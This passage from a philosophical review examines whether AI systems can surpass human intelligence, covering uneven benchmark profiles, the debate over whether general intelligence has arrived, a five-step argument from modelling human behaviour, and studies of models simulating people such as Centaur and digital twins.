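Chalmers's correlation obstacle, the possibility that better programmers might not be better at anything else, would be a small problem in the deep world but a serious one in the contingent world. Machines could surpass people in either world, but in the contingent one developers would have to pay for every improvement, and abilities that are hard to measure or unprofitable would probably improve last.

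### The uneven profiles of current systems

In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of math problems, the best AI system scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Progress on paid work has been slower. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but only about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra had solved nearly all the hardest mathematics problems.

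Few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem, while the freelance projects are ordinary work for the professionals who do them. The two percentages therefore don't measure the same thing, but this difference in difficulty is what makes the profile uneven by human standards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile strange intelligence.

Models' scores on different abilities can correlate strongly even when their profiles are uneven compared with people's, because the correlations depend only on how models compare with each other. If every model's mathematics score rose by 50 points, the correlations would stay the same, but the models' profiles would become much more uneven. The factor analyses therefore support ranking AI models against each other far more than ranking them against people.

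Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people on tests that psychologists use to study particular mental abilities. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Adding a written description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in using the information in the pictures.

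In Raven's matrices, the player works out the missing item in a pattern. People averaged 81% on the picture version in an earlier study, but only about 44% when Haznitrama and colleagues replaced the pictures with strings of symbols. The best models matched or exceeded people on the symbolic version. Models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks, even though a general factor accounted for 75% of the variance in those benchmarks.

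These comparisons involved only ten models and about ten people. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, and newer models may not have the same weaknesses. But the results show that a model can score well on a wide range of standard benchmarks and still fail at something people find easy.

### Whether human-level general intelligence has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They start from the idea, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They don't require a machine to know everything or excel in every field, because no person does.

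Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument based on three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which isn't required because few people achieve it. The argument's conclusion is that the leading language models had already reached the first two.

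In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro reply that this confuses success on benchmarks with general intelligence. Developers may train models on the benchmarks or on very similar material, so high scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform on new tasks. They add that models still depend heavily on people to set tasks and correct mistakes, and that they struggle with long projects.

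Some of their evidence is now outdated. They played down AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions that mostly recombined known techniques, but AI systems have since produced the Navier–Stokes proof and scored almost perfectly on Tier 4. The objection about long projects holds up better, given the results on freelance work.

Other critics object to judging intelligence by performance at all. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have no need to attribute intelligence to language models, because we already know that they work by statistical prediction, and that is enough to explain what they do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gives the example of an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It could pass any written test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour but,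 like the question of consciousness, it doesn't affect the prediction that machines will outperform people.

In the same discussion, Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They first define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, then dismiss the requirement to control a body as human-centred bias, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Story replies that a mind without a body might well be intelligent, but would still lack some of the abilities that their definition seems to require. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI.

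Both complaints seem right, because a system can have a good deal of general intelligence without being an AGI. Chen and colleagues make a strong case that current models have general intelligence. Whether any of them is also an AGI depends on how many cognitive tasks involve pictures, long projects or a body, and how much weight each task gets.

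## The argument from a machine that models human behaviour

Evaluators wouldn't need to agree on how to weight tasks if a machine dominated people, meaning that it did at least as well at every task and better at one. But if someone tries to show this task by task, a longer or more detailed list might reveal an exception. One reply to Kelly tries to cover all tasks at once by arguing that a machine that can model what people do can do whatever they can, and then needs only one further ability to be ahead.

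### The five steps

A model of human behaviour is a system that, given a situation, outputs what a person would do or say in it. The argument runs:

1. In any situation of a certain class, the machine can output what a particular person would do, in about the time that the person would take.
2. Where success depends only on the output, this amounts to doing the task as well as the person.
3. The machine therefore matches the person at every such task.
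4. It beats the person at one or more of them.
5. It therefore dominates the person across these tasks, and nobody needs a weighting to rank the two.

Step 4 requires a machine that does more than model human behaviour, even though any computer can multiply faster than a person. A perfect model of an accountant makes the same mistakes in long division as the accountant and works at the same speed. To outperform the accountant, the machine has to use a calculator for arithmetic and the model for everything else, and switch between them at the right moments.

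An accountant with a calculator dominates the same accountant without one, so the argument could succeed and leave the machine only slightly ahead of humans. Even a slight lead would be enough to refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but a superintelligence has to be much further ahead.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, though several authors have published parts of it. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) come closest in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", so a model that nobody can tell apart from what it imitates must be at least as competent. They add that the reverse is false, because a program can play Go very well in a way that nobody would mistake for a person's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, likewise calls indistinguishability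 a sufficient but not a necessary sign that an AI can program. Proof that machines will never copy people well would therefore refute this argument, but not the prediction that machines will surpass us.

An older, related argument concerns text compression. A compression program saves space by giving the shortest codes to the text it predicts is most likely, so good compression requires good prediction. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing Turing's test. His earlier *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a machine wins Turing's test if its answers fit the judge's idea of a person better than a real person's answers do, so a machine that is not much like a person can fool a judge who has a poor idea of people. Step 1 therefore has to be about what people do, rather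 than what a judge will accept.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI safety, applies step 2 to chess. If you knew exactly where IBM's program Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. Predicting only the result would not let you do this. Anyone can predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur without knowing how it will win, and a program that correctly forecasts that a mathematician will prove a theorem has not proved the theorem itself.

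### Copying the brain

One way to model a person would be to copy the brain that produces the behaviour. Chalmers relies on this possibility in his other argument for equivalence, the premise that machines will reach the human level:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

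Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine because every organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws. He thinks we will be able to emulate the brain because we could in principle simulate physical processes as closely as we like. If he is right, engineers could build a model of a person even if nobody ever learned to predict people's behaviour from records of it. But Chalmers needs only a copy that behaves approximately like an average person, while the five-step argument requires one that does no worse at any task in the class.

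In *Human ≠ AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy adds that computers can run any algorithm a human uses, as well as some that humans can't. This would explain why machines could match us at everything when we couldn't match them. His explanation assumes that human thinking is an algorithm, and the difference he describes is one of speed. A reader of the entry on Vinge's principle objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and make the same moves. Without the time limit in step 1, the same argument would show that people are as good at chess as Deep Blue.

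The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any computer could do everything a mind does. They start from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued in 1961 that, for any machine, a person can see that this statement is true and so can do something the machine can't. Penrose developed the argument in the 1990s.

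There are several good replies. The person can be sure the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system as complicated as a copy of a brain. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) quotes Turing's observation that such theorems limit machines only if we refuse to tolerate an occasional wrong answer. Mathematicians make mistakes too. Turing also thought that a person might be cleverer than any given machine but could not beat all machines at once, since another machine might be cleverer still.

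Chalmers replies that an artificial system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. Penrose believes that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a mechanism, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. *Will AI Succeed?*, by the computer scientist William Rapaport, points out that no proof that thinking is beyond computation is generally accepted. Even if Lucas were right, the machine would fall short only in a small part of mathematics, and the five-step argument could still apply to everything else.

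### Predicting what people write

Developers of language models instead train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Many people infer that such a model can't become more intelligent than the writers it learns from.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) replies that predicting what someone writes can take more intelligence than writing it. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest, which is practically impossible when the primes are long enough. The results section of a scientific paper is similarly hard to predict, because the researchers learned the results from an experiment.

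Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress who knows someone well enough to play them convincingly, mistakes included, need not be error-prone herself. He concludes that the task developers train these models to do is harder than being a human, although he says GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a human in many ways.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the post, agrees that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a person. But he doubts that we can infer much about a model that is nowhere near perfect from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. You would have to break the code to play perfectly, but you could win a third of the time without any skill by choosing at random.

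Christiano considers it an open question whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict people or the human reasoning it reproduces when it predicts them. One test is to ask the model to forecast how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by predicting how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. In 2023, he thought that copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

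Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, agrees that the training task sets no ceiling at the human level, but he rejects the comparison with being human because brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. A friend of his analysed the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, work that requires a brain that can predict the readings of an extremely complicated detector. He argues that what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. Predicting somebody's random slips would waste them, and the easiest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them. Such a system might therefore think much as we do, or quite differently.

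This exchange helps clarify step 1. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone makes up nonsense words, and an imaginary mind gives a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". A machine could invent nonsense words as well as the person does without being able to predict them like this, because any similar word would do. "What a person would do" should therefore mean something the person might well have done, which is a much easier standard to meet than predicting the exact choice. Yudkowsky's argument then mainly supports step 4, because training that pushes a model beyond this standard gives it abilities the person lacks.

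### Human examples as a ceiling

Human data may still limit how far ahead the machine gets. In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal imagines a very advanced language model trained on every chess game between humans but none by computers. It would learn to play like a brilliant human, but Stockfish, a leading chess program, would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replies that text often gives a result before the events that led to it. If the game records list the winner before the moves, one could ask the model to continue a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play better than anyone in the records. titotal accepts that such a model might beat the best human but still expects it to be far worse than Stockfish.

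Both can be right, because asking the model to win draws on the best of what it has learned but doesn't give it chess knowledge it never acquired. Neither outcome weakens the five-step argument, which needs only a tie at chess and an advantage somewhere else. Developers can also add abilities from other sources, for example by having a program learn from its own games. AI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that any ceiling on AI's abilities is above what people had already written.

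### How close the copy has to be

Small differences between the machine and the person add up over a long task. If the machine agrees with the person at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance that it agrees at all n steps is pⁿ.

| Agreement at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
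| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that matches a person's behaviour at 99% of steps will probably depart from the person at least once in a task of a hundred steps. Even a model that matches at 99.9% of steps will probably do so in a job with thousands of steps.

However, these figures are for identical behaviour, and the machine only has to do as well as the person. Even the person would not take the same hundred steps twice. Many departures are harmless, such as choosing a synonym, and the machine can correct others. If it makes a harmful error at 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of these errors, its chance of finishing a hundred steps without lasting damage rises from 37% to 90%. But an uncorrected error can put the machine in a situation unlike anything it has learned from, where it makes more errors, and the table would then be too optimistic.

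Barnett and Besiroglu measure how closely a model matches human behaviour by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert. If a chess program's k-performance is 250 moves with a grandmaster as judge, hardly any game lasts long enough for the grandmaster to tell it from a human expert. They expect such a program to be about as good as a grandmaster, or possibly better.

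That may be slightly generous. If the program plays like a grandmaster except that it gives away its queen once every 250 moves on average, it will do so in about 15% of 40-move games. A judge could easily watch several games without noticing anything odd, but the program would score worse than a real grandmaster. Rare errors matter most in tasks where a single mistake is disastrous.

For language, the number of tokens a judge needs depends on D, the average amount of evidence that each token gives about whether a person or a machine wrote it. An ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs roughly:

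1.76 / D tokens

If D is 0.01, that is 176 tokens, and a model that gives away a tenth as much evidence goes undetected for ten times as many. Human judges miss most of the clues, and Barnett and Besiroglu guess that these judges need between about 10 and 290 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. They also guess that a model would have to go undetected for between 3,000 and 140,000 tokens, up to the length of a book, before it transformed the economy.

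They assume that D shrinks steadily as developers use more computing power but never reaches zero, so a perfect copy would take infinite computation. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimated that even an imperfect copy, a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers, would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Since then, AI systems have produced new mathematics for far less. This is to be expected if copying people is sufficient but not necessary for doing their work.

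### What testing can establish

No amount of questioning can prove that a machine will always do as well as a person. Maguire and colleagues demonstrate this with a box that answers yes or no to any question. An observer can ask a finite number of questions, choosing each based on earlier answers, and must then decide whether the box follows a certain rule on every possible question.

An observer might try to judge, by asking questions, whether a box correctly identifies prime numbers. If the observer accepts some box after a thousand questions, there is a number the observer never asked about, such as 1,000,003. A second box could give the opposite answer for that number and the same answers for all others. The observer would ask it the same questions, get the same answers and accept it too, although at most one of the two boxes is correct for every number. An observer who rejects every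 box is wrong about a box that is correct for every number. Every observer therefore misjudges at least one box.

Maguire and colleagues use "emulation" differently from Chalmers, to mean matching or exceeding human ability without limit, and they conclude that the idea is useless in practice. The proof is sound, but it applies to everything that we judge by its behaviour. No examination can prove that a surgeon will never forget how to operate, and no finite number of sums can prove that a calculator adds correctly. Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-designed test can still justify great confidence. They recommend questions that nobody can foresee and that build on one another, so that memorised answers don't help.

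If a test's questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, it is easy to calculate how much confidence a pass justifies. A machine that fails in one situation in a thousand has only a 5% chance of answering 3,000 such questions without an error. Someone who watches a machine pass can reasonably conclude that it fails less often than once in a thousand situations, but not that it never fails. The claim in step 1 should therefore be that the machine has a high rate of success over tasks of a stated length. This is close to the question Maguire and colleagues prefer, which is how long each human ability resists simulation.

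They also argue that humanity as a whole stays ahead of its machines. For example, within two years of building AlphaGo, people had built AlphaGo Zero, which beat it 100 games to 0. This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but it compares machines with people who have other machines to help them. It also becomes less persuasive as machines do more of the designing.

### Whether the brain is too complex to model

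In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the modelling can't succeed at all. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
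3. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in this way.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one like a turbulent fluid, whose behaviour depends on much more than the last step or two and which cannot be described by averages without losing information. They say that even an approximate model of such a system fails, because its results move away from reality exponentially fast.

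Rapaport's main reply is that "impossible" has two meanings here. Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that nobody currently knows how to model such systems exactly. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof like Turing's, which established that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. They offer no such proof, and instead cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that exact models would require. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

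He also argues that the model can be inexact. A self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but nobody needs a mathematical proof that it will have none. People manage in a complicated world with very incomplete models of it, and they could hardly act if they had to take in everything. There is also no generic human brain. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to get within it, by whatever method works.

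These replies are convincing, and the exponential errors matter less than they seem to. A weather simulation that starts from slightly wrong measurements soon predicts rain on days that turn out to be dry, but the weather it produces is still realistic. Similarly, a model of a novelist could quickly diverge from the book the novelist would have written and still produce one that is just as good. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a reason to doubt that a model could predict a particular person over a long period, but step 1 doesn't require that. They also thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse about almost anything, though they make mistakes.

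### Cost and real time

Kelly accepts that any computer could in principle carry out human thinking, but only with unlimited time and memory. With real limits, he argues, two systems built from very different materials can't do the same things at the same speed, so only something like brain tissue could think very much as we do. He adds that growing such tissue would be expensive, and that the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to have a child instead, since that takes nine months.

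Kelly is right that a copy that takes a year to answer a simple question doesn't match a person, which is why step 1 has a time limit. But it doesn't follow that silicon is always too slow. A language model can draft a page faster than anybody can type it. Kelly's argument is about reproducing human thought processes, so it doesn't apply to a machine that reaches equally good results by a process that suits silicon. A machine's cost also doesn't affect how able it is.

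### From knowing to doing

A machine that knows what an expert would do may still fail to act on that knowledge. Someone who can predict Deep Blue's moves can play them, because moving a chess piece is easy. But predicting a surgeon's next cut is little use without a steady hand and an up-to-date view of the patient. A language model may also be able to imitate an excellent diagnostician when asked but give a mediocre diagnosis otherwise, so its users have to find the right prompt or its developers have to train it to give the better diagnosis by default.

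The restriction in step 2 excludes tasks where it matters who performs them. A machine might write the same condolence letter that a friend would have written, but it would matter to the recipient that the friend hadn't written it. A promise is worth something only if whoever makes it can be held to it. Few of these tasks test intelligence, but some are paid work.

Bodily tasks are a larger exception. A model of a head chef could output everything the chef would say, including orders for supplies and words to calm a nervous cook, but it couldn't taste the sauce or lift a pan. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count gripping things with five fingers among the abilities that require intelligence, and Kelly says we think with our whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system. Chen and colleagues, whose view Daily Nous discusses, hold instead that movement is separable from general intelligence.

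The five-step argument works with either view, but it has to specify the class of situations. If the class contains only work that people can do through a screen and a keyboard, a text model may be enough. If it includes cooking in a kitchen, the machine needs to know what a chef would do and also have sensors and a body that respond about as quickly and precisely as ours.

### Which person the machine models

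A machine that beat an average person at arithmetic and matched them at everything else would meet the argument's formal conditions. But it would be a poor surgeon and translator, and nobody would call it superintelligent.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could, at least in theory, combine the abilities of all people, which no single human can do. A program with good models of the best translator, surgeon and chef could use whichever one suited the task. It would then meet the higher standard of Good's definition by matching a composite of the best performers, although Yampolskiy allows that it might not outperform humanity as a whole.

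Combining experts in this way depends on choosing the right one. Suppose a translator scores 95 for translating and 30 for running a kitchen, and a chef scores 40 and 95. A program that always picks the right model scores 95 on both tasks and dominates each of them. If it picks the wrong model one time in ten, it scores 89.5 for translating and 88.5 for running a kitchen. Its average is still higher than either person's, but it dominates neither, because it is worse than the translator at translating and worse than the chef at running a kitchen.

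There may also be too few examples of outstanding work to learn from. The written record contains far more ordinary work, and the best surgeons seldom write down the reasons for their decisions. Some problems require both medicine and law, and there may be no person who excels at both for the machine to model. The machine could instead simulate a discussion between a doctor and a lawyer, and to match a large organisation it would have to simulate thousands of people. But each added participant adds steps at which the simulation can go wrong.

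### The retreat to inner process

Some philosophers would grant all of this and still deny that the machine is intelligent. Chalmers cites John Searle and Ned Block, who argued in the early 1980s that even an emulation of the human brain might lack consciousness or understanding. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a similar objection in 1949, when he demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if behaviour can't count as evidence of a mind, none of us has a reason to believe in any mind but our own.

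Chalmers thinks Searle and Block are wrong, at least about emulation. He holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important inner aspects of a mind. His view gives less reason to think the same of a system that copied only the brain's outputs, perhaps by a very different process.

But this dispute is about what "intelligent" means, not about performance. A critic who concedes that the machine does every task at least as well as people do, but denies that it is really intelligent, has given up Kelly's objection and is using the word in a different sense. That sense even allows people to be ranked above the machine, because they have intelligence and it has none.

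### Machines that never match us everywhere

Chilson and Schwitzgebel can't make this retreat, because they define intelligence by success in achieving goals. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same mechanisms. The five-step argument requires only that the machine can act as we do. They would instead reject step 1, because they consider AI systems "highly unlikely to replicate every human capacity", given the limits in data and training and the difference in design.

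An earlier blog post by Schwitzgebel, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), describes an even stronger idea from Chilson, who expects AI to combine serious deficits and superhuman skills "inseparably". If she is right, developers can't remove the deficits without losing some of the skills, and a machine that matches humans in every ability may never exist.

Machines differ from us in design, which is a good reason to expect them to make different mistakes. It is a weaker reason to expect that they will always be worse than us at something, because developers can train against the mistakes they find or combine systems with different weaknesses. The claim that skills and deficits are inseparable would need evidence that repairing a deficit reliably damages a skill.

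If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the five-step argument fails for the full range of human tasks but can still succeed for a narrower class, such as written work that takes less than a day. How much that result matters would then depend on how important the excluded tasks are.

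## How well AI systems model human behaviour

Step 1 of the modelling argument is that a machine can output what a particular person would do in any situation of a certain class. Researchers have tested versions of this claim with surveys, laboratory tasks, conversations and chess games. How much each result supports the argument depends on whether the machine had to predict the behaviour of a group, an individual or an expert.

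### Predicting a group, a person or an expert

Suppose 60 of 100 people would answer yes to a survey question. A model that predicts yes for 60 of them, chosen at random, gets the group's average exactly right but predicts only about 52 individuals' answers correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 60 individuals, although it gets the average badly wrong.

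Neither kind of accuracy guarantees expertise. If 98 of the 100 people would misdiagnose a rare disease in the same way, a model that predicts this mistake for everybody is right about 98 people, but the answer it predicts is still the wrong diagnosis. Step 1 requires accuracy about individuals. To match the best people in each field, the machine must also be right about the two who would diagnose the disease correctly.

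Group results are the easiest to reproduce. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had language models play the participants in four classic experiments. Recent models reproduced the results of three, including Stanley Milgram's, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks. The fourth relies on the fact that people's guesses about a quantity can average close to the truth even when most are poor. Some models, including GPT-4, failed to imitate people because their guesses were too accurate, which Aher and colleagues call a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

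Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared how well language models predict the answers of groups and individuals. They gave the models the backgrounds and earlier answers of people in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and tested them on the same people's later answers. With this information, the models' overall spread of answers came closer to the real one, but their predictions of individuals remained limited. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. A model can predict common answers without knowing anything about the person, so this success is poor evidence for step 1.

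### Centaur and its critics

The largest attempt to predict people's choices in experiments is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text records of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The tasks included choosing between slot machines, remembering letters and picking the odd one out of three objects. They set aside the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

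Before each choice, the model gives every option a probability. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that the models typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, 57% and 56% respectively. Centaur scored worse than a specialised model in only one experiment.

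It also did better than both rival models when a familiar task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a slot-machine task had three options, a number that none of its training experiments had used. It predicted people's answers in logical reasoning better than Llama did, even though Binz and colleagues had deliberately left that subject out of the training data.

These scores are less relevant to step 1 than they look. Centaur saw everything the person had done so far before it predicted the next choice, so its own errors never built up. A machine that does somebody's job has to continue from its own earlier actions, and its errors can build up over a long task.

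Binz and colleagues also tested this in three tasks by feeding Centaur's choices back to it. In a choice between two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and was about as willing as people to try the less familiar machine. In another task, its simulated participants used the same range of strategies as real ones. This is better evidence for step 1, though it shows only that Centaur behaves as some person might. Its training data contained little about who the participants were, and Binz and colleagues want to add details such as age and personality so that later models can capture individual differences.

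Several critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) examined the four tasks it predicts best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four after Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and even after they replaced them with an order to always answer J, which it evidently did not follow. When they left only the list of the person's choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether someone tends to repeat an answer or alternate. They also cite an earlier paper, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which reported similar results when only the crucial information was removed from the instructions.

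The test with the false instruction is less damaging to Centaur than it sounds. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, and in the earlier choices it was given, people were not pressing J every time. A psychologist asked to predict their next choice would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it made some use of them. But the results show that a model can predict choices well by extending a pattern in earlier ones. This doesn't help at the start of a new task, when the model has only the instructions to work from.

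University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from a human's. According to O'Grady's (2025) news article in *Science*, critics point out that it recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. To a psychologist this is a plain failure, and it counts against step 1 of the five-step argument. But it also supports step 4, because Centaur is better than people at remembering digits.

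Critics also object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls it a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference from matching behaviour to matching mechanisms. These objections are important to anyone who wants a theory of the mind, but they don't affect the five-step argument, which depends only on behaviour.

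### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were.

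Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's actual survey answer. The third column divides this rate by the participants' own consistency, which is the usual way to report such results. The last column instead shows each method's improvement over always choosing the most common answer, as a share of the improvement needed to match the participants' consistency.

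| Method | Accuracy | Relative to own consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
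| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the fairest guide to step 1, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% in the third column without using any knowledge of the individual. By the last column's measure, the best simulation from Claude gets about two thirds of the way to modelling a person as well as that person's own answers do. The interviews contained explicit answers to about a tenth of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four tenths. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

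Predictions for the economic games were much less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, those based on the interview and survey were off by an average of 0.29, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money. It seems that people's accounts of their lives and values are little help in predicting how they will act when money is at stake, or at least that the model can't use them to do so.

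*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 version of the simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves, but it found digital twins less impressive on unfamiliar material. Each twin was given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also reports, these twins had scored 88% on the same measure. Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each person's responses with their twin's.

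They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the two responses, divided by the range of the scale.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random responses | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's own responses | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

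Twins given hundreds of additional answers were hardly more accurate than those given only demographic details. The extra answers did more to improve how the twins ranked people relative to one another, which raised the correlation. For example, suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins give ratings of 3 and 5, the order is right, but each rating is off by one point, just as it would be if both twins gave a 3. The correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins tended to give perfect answers to knowledge questions that people often got wrong.

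Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, but other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it builds on an older model. The twins also showed some famous psychological effects in the classic experiments but not in a new experiment designed to produce the same effect, which suggests they had learned about the originals from their training data.

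The difference between these results and Park and colleagues' is probably due more to the questions than to the models. Someone's opinions on religion and politics predict their other opinions on those subjects better than they predict their reaction to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on their survey and got the opposite result. Their best simulations agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%, while Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, found clear signs of individual modelling only for certain traits and models, and warns that a low average error is not evidence of individual modelling.

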